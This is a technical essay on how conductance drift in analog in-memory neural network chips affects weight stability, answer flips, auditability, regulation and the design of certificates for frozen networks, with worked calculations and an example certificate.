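If the network tolerates errors of this size, its accuracy should stay about the same, although an input near the boundary between two classes may get a different answer after the refresh. The main advantage of refreshing the weights over leaving them alone is that errors stop accumulating, since every print starts from the same file. But a test of one print is only indirect evidence about the next. If a refresh leaves several important weights wrong in the same direction, the operator will find out only by testing again.

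### A rewrite restarts the drift

Phase-change devices pose a further problem because each programming pulse restarts their drift. *PCM-trace* (2021) deliberately uses a RESET pulse to do this. The weaker SET pulses also restart drift. *Mixed-precision deep learning based on computational memory* (2020) reports drift after each of 20 successive SET pulses in a test of 10,000 devices.

With a drift exponent of 0.06, the conductance falls by about 20 per cent between 25 and 1,000 seconds after writing, but only by about 4 per cent between the end of the first day and the end of the second. Refreshing a day-old array restarts the drift, so the conductance falls quickly again.

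A device refreshed daily loses 39 per cent of its conductance each day, measured from 25 seconds after the write. If it were left alone after the first day, it would lose 30 per cent of its remaining conductance over the rest of the year. Daily refresh therefore causes more drift each day than the device would otherwise undergo in the next 364 days.

Refresh still keeps the weights closer to the file. If a digital factor removes the average loss, daily refresh limits the relative spread between devices to about 16 per cent, whereas without refresh it reaches 28 per cent by the end of the year. But daily refresh also makes the weights less steady, so the operator has to decide whether closeness to the file or steadiness matters more.

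A very short interval would achieve both, but it isn't practical. To keep an ordinary device within 5 per cent of its conductance at 25 seconds, the chip would have to rewrite it about once a minute. If each rewrite takes ten seconds, rewriting would use a sixth of the chip's time. The film device of Syed and colleagues drifts more slowly, with an exponent of 0.006, so it could go a day and a half between rewrites at the same tolerance.

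Resistive memory has a similar fast phase. In the IBM toolkit's model, two thirds of the scatter that builds up over a year returns in the first hour after a refresh. Refresh is more useful against read disturb, because it restores the full gap in a cell whose gap is about to close after millions of reads.

### The conflict with a write lock

A customer or regulator might want a freeze that nobody can undo. A manufacturer could provide it by disabling the write circuits for good, for example with a fuse that cuts off the programming voltage. This lock protects the weights permanently on a digital chip, but on an analog chip the weights still drift from the values in the network's file, and the lock prevents anyone from restoring them.

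Leaving the write path open creates the opposite risk, because the circuit that restores the weights could also replace them. In the first Delft design, the detector starts the write circuit automatically. Song and colleagues describe devices in the field that receive their trained weights from the cloud, so an attacker would have an opportunity to substitute different weights at every refresh. An outside observer sees the same pulses and the same pause in service whichever weights the chip loads.

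Advocates of refresh can reply that the write path should accept only the approved file. The manufacturer stores the file's hash in memory that nobody can alter. Before each refresh, a controller on the chip computes the hash of the digital copy and keeps the programming voltage off unless the two hashes match. The controller can only move devices towards the values in the file, because it has no command for writing a chosen value to a chosen device. It also records every refresh.

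This protects well against someone loading a different network, provided that the check happens on the chip and covers the same data that the write circuit then uses. But write-and-verify still relies on its own read circuit, so if the reference in that circuit is 10 per cent off, the controller programs every device 10 per cent wrong and records a success. An attacker who cannot change the file might also provoke refreshes, perhaps with inputs that disturb the sensor cells, until the devices wear out. A limit on daily refreshes would prevent that, but it would also delay rewrites that the chip needs.

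Reverse reads can maintain some cells even after writing is permanently locked, because the scheme of Xun and colleagues does not use the write circuits. But anyone who controls the direction and number of reads can also slowly move the weights away from the values in the file, and the lock does not prevent this.

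## Whether the same accuracy means the same network

Engineers who correct, stabilise or refresh analog weights mostly judge the result by average accuracy. But a network's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same, and the average does not show how many answers changed or for which inputs.

### How many answers can change

In the ResNet-32 experiment, accuracy with one correction factor per layer started at 93.75 per cent and stayed above 92.6 per cent for a day. On 10,000 test images, a fall to exactly 92.6 per cent would reduce the right answers from 9,375 to 9,260, so at least 115 answers would have changed.

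The true number could be much larger, because the drifted network may also have corrected some of its 625 earlier mistakes. If it corrected 200, it must have made 315 new ones, for a total of 515 changed answers. If it corrected all 625, it must have made 740 new ones, for a total of 1,365. Recalibrating the batch normalization kept accuracy above 93.5 per cent, which lowers the minimum to 25 changed answers but the maximum only to 1,275.

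A less accurate network can change more of its answers while keeping the same accuracy. The simulated ResNet-34 started at 71.9 per cent on ImageNet and stayed above 71 per cent for a year, so up to 57 per cent of its answers could have changed.

All these numbers are limits. To find the actual number, we have to compare the answers image by image. Researchers already compare answers one by one for compressed language models, whose weights also change slightly, for example when engineers store them with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that a compressed model can have about the same accuracy as the original even when many answers have changed from right to wrong, because a similar number have changed from wrong to right. They call these changes flips.

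*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) proposes a fuller way of reporting such tests and points out that it needs no additional experiment. The same is true of drift tests, because measuring accuracy after a day already requires computing every answer, and anyone who kept the first day's answers can count the flips.

An analog chip needs one extra comparison, between two runs a few minutes apart, to count the answers that change from read noise alone. Only changed answers beyond that number are evidence that the weights have changed.

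### When an answer flips

A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Errors in the weights change the output when they reverse this gap.

The calculation is simplest for a linear output layer, in which each score is a weighted sum of the inputs x_j. If δ_Aj and δ_Bj are the errors in the weights for classes A and B, the gap between the two scores shifts by

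Σ_j (δ_Aj − δ_Bj) x_j

If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation s, the shift has a standard deviation of

√2 × s × √(x_1² + x_2² + …)

The last factor is the length of the input vector. A hundred inputs of size 1, for example, have a length of 10. On a scale where the largest weight is 1, Joshi and colleagues measured a typical error of about 0.04 just after programming. The standard deviation of the shift is then √2 × 0.04 × 10, or 0.57, and the chance that the two classes change places depends on the margin:

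| Margin | Chance of reversal, weight error 0.04 | Chance of reversal, weight error 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 33% |
| 1 | 4% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 4% |

Doubling the weight error makes a margin of 2 as fragile as a margin of 1 was before.

These percentages assume that the shift follows a normal distribution. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) found that changes in the outputs of whole networks follow one in simulations of device variation, but it offers no formal proof.

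The total number of flips depends mostly on how many inputs are nearly tied. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an approximate formula for this:

flip rate ≈ density of margins near zero × average size of the shift / 2

The density is the share of inputs per unit of margin, and dividing by two excludes shifts that widen the gap, since these flip nothing. Suppose 3 per cent of 10,000 test images have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1. A shift with a standard deviation of 0.57 has an average size of 0.45, so about 68 answers flip. Accuracy may hardly change, because when two classes have nearly equal scores, the network is often right only about half the time. The flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right then mostly cancel.

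Felicio measured flips in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models, counting the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) as the model's answer. Compression reduced the margins about as often as it increased them. Most methods also disturbed the margins about as much as random weight noise that changed the model's probabilities to the same degree. These results support using a random-error model even for changes that are not random, but none of the copies had drifted on a chip.

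### Errors that move together

Independence is the least secure assumption in the margin calculation. Correlated drift can make flips much rarer or much more common.

As in the small two-output crossbar, the network's answers stay the same if every weight in the output layer loses the same fraction of its value, but they can change if the digital circuit adds constants to the scores. Suppose the weights favour class A by 3 and the constants favour class B by 2, so A wins by 1. After the weights lose 40 per cent, they favour A by only 1.8, and B wins by 0.2.

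Errors that differ between classes do more harm. If every weight for A falls by 0.04 and every weight for B rises by 0.04, each of the hundred inputs shifts the gap by 0.08. The total shift is 8, which is 14 times the standard deviation for independent errors of the same size. Two columns are unlikely to move this uniformly in opposite directions, but reads of one polarity do push many cells the same way. *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), a simulator for these chips, treats random drift separately from drift towards the highest or lowest conductance.

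Errors of this size can cause a shift of at most 8. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) proves that if no weight in the output layer is wrong by more than ε, the gap between two classes' scores can change by at most 2ε times the sum of the absolute values of that layer's inputs. An answer whose margin is larger than this bound will not change, whether or not the errors are independent.

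This nearly guarantees the same answer, but only if every error has a firm limit. A standard deviation doesn't provide one, because among hundreds of thousands of devices some will be off by more than four standard deviations. For errors in an earlier layer, the bound also grows with every layer between that one and the output. Each of these layers multiplies the bound by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. If that sum is 5 in each of ten layers, the bound becomes almost ten million times as large, and no realistic margin exceeds it.

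*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) criticises these bounds as far too imprecise because they assume the worst case in every layer. Instead, it derives the smallest weight change that would alter an output. It also describes a 2020 method that certifies a region of weight settings within which the network's prediction cannot change. Tsai and colleagues note that this certification requires extra optimization and computation.

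Depth makes networks more sensitive in practice, too. When *CorrectNet* (2022) added random variations to the weights of two image classifiers, VGG16 lost accuracy more steeply than LeNet-5, which has fewer layers. A calculation for the last layer alone therefore probably underestimates the flips in a deep network.

Random tests can also miss the most harmful combinations of errors. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for the combination that lowers accuracy most while each error stays within the limits that write-and-verify enforces. On representative networks, the worst combinations brought the error rate close to 100 per cent. As many as 100,000 random simulations produced no failures nearly as severe, even though their average had apparently settled.

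Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such a combination may be extremely rare. For practical use, they recommend the accuracy that 99 per cent of cases reach. This figure is a better guide to an individual chip than the mean is, but it still doesn't show which answers have changed.

### Which answers change

In the reset-only experiment, the researchers mapped the test images so that similar ones were close together and each bear species formed a cluster. They then marked the images that the network, running on a real array, had classified correctly after training but misclassified 8 or 20 days later. According to *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, these few images typically lay at the edges of the clusters.

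This matches the margin calculation, since images near a boundary between classes tend to have small margins. But the evidence is limited because the map shows similarity rather than margins and comes from a single trained network. The map also marks only new mistakes, so it does not show how many answers changed in total.

Studies of compressed language models support this. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites Proskurina and colleagues, who found that compression mostly reduced confidence on examples where the original model's confidence was already low.

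Such flips can matter because a borderline input may be important, as when a patient's scan is hard to classify, although an engineer can fairly argue that they do little harm because the network was close to guessing on these inputs anyway. Drift also changes the network without notice. Retraining a digital network changes some of its answers too, and users accept this when they install a new version, but that version has a number and a release date, and its maker can test it before anyone uses it.

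Flips may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose a test set contains 9,000 images of one group of people and 1,000 of another. If the network gains 50 right answers in the larger group and loses 50 in the smaller one, its overall accuracy stays the same, but its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points for the smaller group and rises by about half a point for the larger one. This could happen if the smaller group's images tend to lie nearer the decision boundaries. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware design and the fairness of a neural network*, identify device variability as one of the hardware properties that affect fairness.

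### Tasks without a margin

A classifier gives the same answer until an error exceeds the margin. When a network outputs a number or a direction instead, almost any change in its weights changes the output at least slightly.

Rudge, Izzo and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors*, simulated a network that steers a spacecraft. The network learned from examples of optimal control to compute the thrust from the craft's current state. They used IBM's toolkit, with its phase-change model and the resistive-memory model based on the NeuRRAM chip. They measured the loss as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the network's output and the optimal output, so a perfect match scores 0.

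After one second of drift, the loss had hardly changed. It then grew as follows:

| Time since programming | Loss on phase-change memory | Loss on resistive memory |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.4 to 1.6 times the original | about 1.3 times |
| 48 hours | 2 times | 1.5 times |

The original loss was about 0.07. Expressed as a single angle between two directions, that is about 22 degrees, and twice the loss is about 31 degrees. These angles are already large before any drift. Rudge and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the analog and digital networks to programming errors and read noise, and consider the effect of drift negligible or easy to compensate for. They did not simulate a flight, in which each wrong thrust would change the network's next input, so the effect on the spacecraft's path is unknown.

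The follow-up study, *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (Rudge, Dold and colleagues, 2025), changed the function that the network's units apply to their inputs from a smooth ramp to a sine. This reduced the initial loss from about 0.07 to 0.02. But the new network's performance deteriorated quickly after only half a second of drift, while the older one had lasted far longer.

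The difference seems to depend on how strongly a network's output reacts to small changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity, and it was about 355 for the sine network and about 3 for a version with a much gentler sine. The gentler version started with a higher loss but withstood drift much better. Rudge and colleagues compared only a few networks, so this is a correlation, not a general law. They conclude that loss alone is not enough to judge a network for this hardware. Two networks with the same score on the day of the freeze can therefore have quite different scores a day later.

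### Whether an audit of the copy holds on the chip

A network's digital file is usually easier to inspect than the chip itself. Inspectors can test the file for private data, look for dangerous answers, or work out which inputs led to a decision. These findings apply to the chip only if its drifted weights preserve the property the inspectors examined.

Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, asked this question about privacy. In model inversion, an attacker gradually adjusts an image until the network assigns it strongly to a chosen class. The result resembles a typical member of that class, which could be sensitive if the class is one person's face. They ran the same attack on a spiking network in software and on a simulated resistive-memory chip with the same trained weights, then scored each reconstruction's similarity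 to the closest test image from its class, with 1 meaning identical.

Moving the network to the simulated chip made little difference. Accuracy on handwritten digits changed from 96.3 to 95.9 per cent, and for one representative digit the similarity changed from 0.368 to 0.360. They then altered the chip in several ways and averaged the similarity over the digits:

| State of the simulated chip | Accuracy | Similarity of the reconstruction |
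|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Conductance drift | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Weight noise | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Shifted firing thresholds | 70.2% | 0.498 |
| Deleted spikes | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Drift lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but made the reconstructions 7 per cent more similar to real images. The last two rows are stronger evidence that accuracy does not indicate how much a network leaks, because they have the same accuracy but very different similarities.

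Drift had a modest effect, smaller than that of removing one smoothing term from the attack, which raised the similarity from 0.323 to 0.401. The study is also a simulation of small networks, and its reconstructions show typical class members, not individual training images. Still, an inspector who had measured leakage on the digital file would have slightly underestimated it for the drifted chip, and could not have detected the difference from the accuracy figure.

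No published experiment seems to have tested whether an explanation computed on a digital copy still holds on a drifted chip. A small example shows why it might not. Suppose a score is the sum of two inputs with weights 3 and 1, and both inputs are 1. The score is 4, and the first input contributes three quarters of it. If the weights drift to 1.8 and 2.2, the score is still 4, but the second input now contributes more than the first. An explanation based on the original weights would therefore be wrong about which input matters more on the chip. The score can also change for other inputs. If the first input is 2 and the second is 0, it falls from 6 to 3.6.

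An experiment could test this without reading any conductances. The experimenter would change one input at a time on both the copy and the chip, rank the inputs by their effect on each one's answer, and compare the two rankings, repeating the test as the chip ages. Several runs at each age would separate drift from read noise.

Audits that look for rare failures are especially hard to transfer from a digital copy to the chip. If an inspector runs 10,000 randomly chosen tests on the copy and finds no dangerous answers, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the copy's true rate is below 3 in 10,000. But in the earlier example, weight errors changed about 68 answers in 10,000. The inspector can't apply the same limit to the chip without reason to think that none of the changed answers is dangerous.

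## What a certificate for a frozen analog network could promise

Regulators seldom ask whether a trained network's weights have changed, because on digital hardware they can assume the weights stay fixed. Their rules mostly distinguish models that have finished learning from those that keep learning after deployment. An analog chip with its write circuits off has finished learning, but its weights and some of its outputs still change.

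### Rules that presume a fixed model

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, published a discussion paper titled *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same answer to the same input and "does not change with use".

The first condition requires the same outputs. An analog chip fails a literal reading of it within seconds, since read noise alone can decide between two nearly tied classes. The second condition prohibits change "with use". Phase-change devices drift whether or not anyone uses them, so a chip made of them could lose 39 per cent of its conductance in a day and, oddly, still pass, while a resistive-memory chip whose cells shift a little at every read would fail.

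The FDA's paper contrasts locked algorithms with adaptive ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process, and places products on a spectrum between the two. A drifting network doesn't fit on this spectrum because its function changes without a learning process. The paper covers software that does its medical job without being part of a hardware medical device. A drifting network may fall outside that scope, because its weights are the conductances of one particular chip, which makes it hard to say where the software ends.

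The FDA's rules on changes allow more change than its definition does. A manufacturer must submit a software change for review if it significantly affects the device's performance, safety or effectiveness, so smaller changes can go ahead without review. This is a tolerance, but it applies to performance and to deliberate changes. The 2019 paper goes further and proposes that manufacturers specify future changes in advance, including how they will make and test them. Congress wrote a version of this idea into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024.

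A monthly recalibration fits this kind of plan well because the manufacturer can specify the data, the permitted range and the test in advance. Drift fits less well because the manufacturer can predict the average curve, but nobody chooses when a particular weight changes.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* compares the approaches of aviation's two main regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA wants training to take place offline and concentrates on a static inference model under configuration control, meaning that engineers record the exact version and every change to it. Applicants must show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware does not degrade its behaviour. The hardware must then stay consistent with what EASA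 validated, and any change to it calls for an analysis of the consequences.

Programming a network into conductances is a move of this kind, and a good chip could initially pass the test. The requirement for consistent hardware is harder to meet. If a shift in conductance counts as a change of hardware, the applicant would need a new analysis every day. If it does not, checking this requirement would not reveal the drift.

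The FAA separates "learned" from "learning" systems and intends its first approvals for static models, which are not updated after deployment. An analog chip is "learned" but not static. The FAA has described properties that applicants should measure on the deployed system, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Measuring these properties suits analog hardware better than requiring an unchanged model, because an applicant can give each figure with a range and measure it again later.

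The two regulators hope to rely on a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It starts with offline supervised learning, according to de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the first version excludes the two most safety-critical levels of equipment. It does include a step in which engineers confirm that the trained model keeps its performance on the real hardware. For an analog chip, the result would depend on when they checked.

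None of these aviation texts was final law in October 2026. EASA describes its March 2024 concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation directors that it had proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 to adapt them to each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a new draft of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. These additions concern how a model learns or what it may do, but they don't address whether it stays the same on its hardware.

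SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a June 2026 target for their joint standard, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA's conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect "performance degradation" and "data drift" after deployment. Data drift is a change in the inputs to a fixed model, whereas on an analog chip the model itself can change. Monitoring performance could reveal either problem, but somebody would then have to identify which one it was, because new training data does not repair a drifting conductance.

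Any tolerance for change in these texts applies to performance. Under EASA's definition of learning assurance, for instance, a model must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance". None of the provisions described here gives a tolerance for the stored weights, so an applicant with an analog chip would have to propose one.

### Oversight of hardware that changes

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that this gap exists across AI regulation. In its view, frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST assume that weights are static and that a developer can record them. Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain, can break this assumption because many of them learn while they work. An auditor's copy of the weights may therefore be out of date within a day.

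Their remedy is to track the weight-change ratio. Many such chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule updates a synapse, and the ratio is the fraction of all weights flagged in a given period. A low, steady value would show that the model is mostly frozen, and a sudden rise would point to learning or tampering.

This works for learning but not for drift, because drift raises no flag. In the 90-day test of reset-only programming, the conductance of 9.3 per cent of the devices changed by 3 µS or more while nobody wrote to them, yet the weight-change ratio for those 90 days would be zero. A better statistic for a frozen analog chip would be the share of devices that have moved outside a stated tolerance, which the chip would estimate by reading a random sample. A sample of 1,000 devices would estimate the 9.3 per cent figure to within about 2 percentage points.

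Kashif and colleagues also overstate their case when they say that neuromorphic systems resist every kind of audit. Their main example of an efficient chip, IBM's NorthPole, ran a language model with 4-bit digital weights, which an inspector can hash like any other file. An inspector can also test a frozen analog chip from outside, provided the tests are repeated. Kashif and colleagues' proposal to classify hardware by whether its weights are static, learn continuously or work "through analog state changes" is more useful here, because it would give drifting chips their own category.

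*On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides chip failures into those present when a chip leaves the factory and those that develop during its life. The later failures may start inside the device or come from its surroundings. No factory test can rule them out, so the chip must also be tested in the field, either at intervals or continuously.

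A full accuracy test takes too long to repeat often. Spyrou and colleagues describe short test sets that a chip can store in its own memory and replay when idle. One way to build such a set is to choose inputs that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, since a small fault is more likely to change their class. In the earlier example of a linear output layer, about 19 of 100 images with a margin of 0.5 would change class, compared with fewer than one of 100 images drawn at random.

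The same sensitivity makes the short set a poor measure of accuracy. Spyrou and colleagues report a separate method for estimating accuracy, which uses a regression model to predict the full accuracy from the network's responses to a few inputs. Its designers fitted the model on simulated networks with disturbed weights, and they warn that faults other than weight errors would make the prediction misleading. The simulated errors must also resemble the real ones. A model fitted only on independent errors may mispredict the accuracy of a chip whose cells have all shifted in the same direction.

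Some traditional safeguards work poorly against drift. Triple redundancy runs three copies of a system and takes a majority vote, on the assumption that no two copies fail at once. But three analog copies programmed on the same day all lose conductance together. The vote would remove some of the random differences between the copies, though not the shift they share.

### Time since programming

A certificate for a digital model can carry an ordinary expiry date. For phase-change memory, the useful quantity is the ratio between the age of the devices at the end of the certificate and their age at the baseline. If L is the fraction of conductance that the certificate allows an average device to lose, the drift law gives

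t_end / t_baseline = (1 − L)^(−1/ν)

With an exponent of 0.06 and a permitted loss of 5 per cent, the ratio is 2.35. If the inspector takes the baseline one day after programming, the certificate expires 2.35 days after programming. If the inspector waits 30 days, the certificate lasts until day 71. With an exponent of 0.006, as in the best film devices, the ratio is about 5,200, and a certificate with a one-day baseline would last 14 years if the drift law held for that long.

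The certificate's validity period starts at the last programming pulse, not at the sale, and it continues while the power is off. A chip stored for six months has therefore used six months of its certificate. The certificate needs to include the programming date, held in digital memory that the chip can't alter, and a rule that any rewrite voids the certificate until someone measures a new baseline.

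Resistive memory needs a different starting point. In He and colleagues' arrays, the conductance took about 80 hours to level off. A baseline measured after four days would exclude most of this relaxation, but later reads could still change the conductance.

### Temperature

Heat immediately raises the conductance of the glass in a phase-change device, but this effect disappears on cooling. Heat also speeds up slower conductance changes that remain after the device cools.

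The first effect is large. In the unlined cells of Sarwat and colleagues, warming a glassy device from 300 to 310 kelvin should raise its conductance by about 30 per cent, which corresponds to an activation energy of 0.21 eV. Near room temperature, this is 2.7 per cent per degree. Between 0 and 60 °C, the device's conductance would rise fivefold. A device with less glass should respond less, because less of its resistance comes from the glass. Heat therefore also changes the ratios between the weights.

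A network can stay accurate despite this if the chip corrects for it. Engineers measured 10,000 phase-change devices, of the common type with a glassy dome, as both temperature and age varied, and built a model that reproduces the combined effect on each conductance state. They then tested a simple layered network, a convolutional one and a recurrent one, with more than 1.1 million phase-change weights. One scaling factor per array was enough to prevent any significant loss of accuracy.

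This is good evidence that a certificate could guarantee performance over a range of temperatures. It doesn't support guaranteeing that the weights stay the same, since the networks worked even though their conductances had changed. The result also depends on when the chip measures its factor. If a glassy device warms by two degrees after a calibration, its conductance is already more than 5 per cent too high. A certificate should therefore limit how much the temperature changes between calibrations, as well as the highest and lowest temperatures.

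Because of the slower effects, the certificate would also need to limit temperature during storage. In Antolini and colleagues' study, simulated accuracy fell by a further 4.8 per cent over 64 hours at 85 °C without drift compensation. A chip left in a hot car may lose some accuracy this way while switched off, and a log that records temperatures only during operation would not show the exposure.

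### What a hot test can and cannot predict

Nobody can watch a chip for ten years before selling it. Manufacturers of memory instead bake samples at a high temperature and calculate how long the same change would take in normal use. The calculation uses the Arrhenius law, according to which the rate of a process with one energy barrier E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). The acceleration factor between use and test is then

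A = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Take the 0.8 eV barrier that Shim and colleagues use for vacancies in hafnium oxide, with use at 27 °C and a test at 150 °C. The factor is about 8,100, so 11 hours in the oven stand for ten years. The answer depends heavily on the barrier:

| Barrier | Hours at 150 °C that stand for ten years at 27 °C |
|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 103 |
| 0.8 eV | 11 |
| 1.0 eV | 1.1 |

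If a laboratory assumes 1.0 eV when the true barrier is 0.8 eV, its 1.1-hour test covers about one year of use instead of ten.

The laboratory finds the barrier by baking samples at two or more temperatures and comparing how long they last. Suppose cells leave their conductance level after 10 hours at 150 °C and after 1 hour at 200 °C. The barrier is then 0.79 eV, and the predicted life at 27 °C is 8.6 years. If the hotter cells had lasted 1.25 hours, the prediction would be 3.6 years, and if they had lasted 0.8 hours, it would be 20 years. A modest error in one oven time therefore changes the predicted life by a factor of more than two. Tests at a third temperature, closer to normal use, reduce this risk but take much longer.

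The method can also fail because heat speeds up a process with a high energy barrier more than one with a low barrier, so the process that dominates in the oven may hardly matter at room temperature. In phase-change memory, for example, a hot test may show crystallization, which raises the conductance, whereas the main change in ordinary use is drift, which lowers it. A prediction based on the test would then be wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size.

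Structural relaxation has no single energy barrier. The glass crosses low barriers first and higher ones later, so the acceleration factor changes during the test. If atoms attempt a jump 10^13 times a second, a glass crosses barriers of up to about 1.2 eV in an hour at 85 °C, which would take 66 days at 27 °C. Ten hours at 85 °C correspond to 2.8 years at 27 °C, which is nearly 16 times the 66 days. An engineer who calculated a constant factor from the first hour would underestimate how much the full test had aged the glass.

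The definition of failure matters as much as the temperature. A retention test for digital memory checks whether each cell still returns the right bit, so a cell can pass even after its conductance has changed a lot. A test for analog weights has to track the conductance itself at every level the network uses. Erfanijazi et al. and He et al. both found the largest changes at intermediate levels, so an oven test of only the highest and lowest levels would make the array look much more stable than it is.

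The number of cells tested also limits the claim. If none of 1,000 cells fails in the oven, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent would fail. A network the size of ResNet-32 has 723,444 devices in differential pairs, so it could still have up to about 2,200 failures. Cells in an oven usually have no voltage applied, so the test does not show how reading affects them.

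### How fast a network uses up its reads

At 1,000 reads a second, a working chip would use up the 45,000 reads of the 25-hour test in 45 seconds.

In a convolutional network, the layers that cover the most positions of an image reach that point first. The table is for a network that processes small photographs. Its layers work on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, except the final layer, which the chip uses once per image. The figures assume that the chip stores each layer once and that a camera supplies 30 images a second.

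| Layer | Reads per image | Time to reach 45,000 reads | Reads in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 grid | 1,024 | 1.5 seconds (44 images) | 970 billion |
| 16 × 16 grid | 256 | 6 seconds (176 images) | 240 billion |
| 8 × 8 grid | 64 | 23 seconds (703 images) | 61 billion |
| Final layer | 1 | 25 minutes (45,000 images) | 0.95 billion |

A certificate for 45,000 reads that doesn't name a layer could cover 44 images or 45,000, depending on the layer. The useful figure is the read count for the busiest layer. A designer can lower that count by storing several copies of the layer and dividing the positions among them, but this takes more devices.

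The voltage and length of each read also matter. If every read lasts 10 nanoseconds, the busiest devices spend about 2.7 hours of the year under voltage. That is about 40 times the 250 seconds for which Wei and colleagues tested their cells at 0.3 V, and nearly 50,000 times the 0.2 seconds that Shim and colleagues covered at that voltage. With one-microsecond reads, the yearly total would be 11 days.

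This total is still short enough to test directly. A manufacturer can read sample arrays continuously for the full 2.7 hours at the real voltage, so this part of the certificate needs no extrapolation. Counting reads in service is also simple, because the chip doesn't need a counter for every cell. The number of images multiplied by 1,024 gives an upper limit for all of them.

### An example

The certificate below is for an imaginary phase-change chip that sorts photographs into ten classes. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real manufacturer would have to support each one with tests like those above.

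1. This certificate covers one chip, number 0417. The manufacturer programmed it on 1 March 2027 from a file whose hash appears below, and an inspector recorded the baseline on 2 March, 24 hours later. On that day the chip classified 9,320 of the 10,000 reference images correctly.
2. Until 1 March 2028, the chip will classify at least 9,250 of these images correctly, and at most 300 of them will get a different answer from the one on the baseline day. The answer to an image is the one that the chip gives most often in five runs.
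3. The chip works between 10 and 40 °C, and its temperature never exceeds 60 °C, even in storage.
4. The chip processes at most 100 million images, with reads of no more than 0.3 V and 10 nanoseconds.
5. The controller may multiply the output of each layer by one factor. It measures the factors every hour and after any change of 2 °C, and it logs them. Each factor must stay within 10 per cent of the value that the manufacturer's published model gives for that date and temperature. No other number in the network may change.
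6. Nobody rewrites any device. The certificate ends if anyone does so, or if the chip exceeds any of these limits.

Of the three possible guarantees, the certificate makes only one, that the network's performance on one test will stay the same for one year. The weights can still change. With a drift exponent of 0.06, the certificate remains valid even though the average device loses 30 per cent of its conductance between the baseline and the end of the year.

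The certificate only partly guarantees the same outputs. Up to 300 of the reference images, or 3 per cent, may change class, and for other images the certificate gives only an estimate. Without the limit, the chip could misclassify hundreds of images it used to get right, correctly classify hundreds it used to get wrong, and still pass.

A manufacturer with better devices could add a clause about the weights. For an array with reset-only programming, it might promise that at least 88 per cent of devices stay within 3 µS of their starting values during 90 days of storage at 23 °C, slightly below the 90.7 per cent that did so in the 90-day test. This is weaker than a promise of identical weights, but an inspector could check it by measurement.

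The designer could have the chip give no answer when the scores of the top two classes differ by less than a set threshold. The certificate would then guarantee stable answers for the remaining images and limit how many can go unanswered. Because weight errors grow as the chip ages, the threshold has to be large enough for the errors expected at the end of the certificate's term.

### How an inspector could check it

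The inspector first checks the digital records. The hash must match the approved file, the image counter must be below 100 million, and the temperature log must have no gaps. The logged factors should follow the published model. A sudden 15 per cent jump in a factor may mean that devices have failed or that somebody has rewritten the array.

Next, the inspector runs the 10,000 reference images five times and compares the answers for each image with the baseline. This is more precise than comparing two overall accuracy figures. Suppose 120 images have gone from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right. The net loss is 40 images, or 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 14 images (√200), or 0.14 points. If the inspector had used a fresh set of 10,000 images each time, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.36 points, and a loss of 0.4 points would have been hard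 to distinguish from chance.

Part of the difference may come from read noise. To find out how much, the inspector needs a second set of five runs from the baseline day. If 50 majority answers differed between the two baseline sets, read noise could account for 50 of the changes a year later. The inspector should also repeat the test near 10 and 40 °C, because a pass at 22 °C in a laboratory is weak evidence of how the chip behaves across the rest of its permitted temperature range.

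The reference images should not be the only test, because the manufacturer knows them and could choose a network, or scaling factors within the 10 per cent limit, to suit them. The inspector can keep a second set of images secret, record the chip's outputs for it on the baseline day, and use it for the same comparison.

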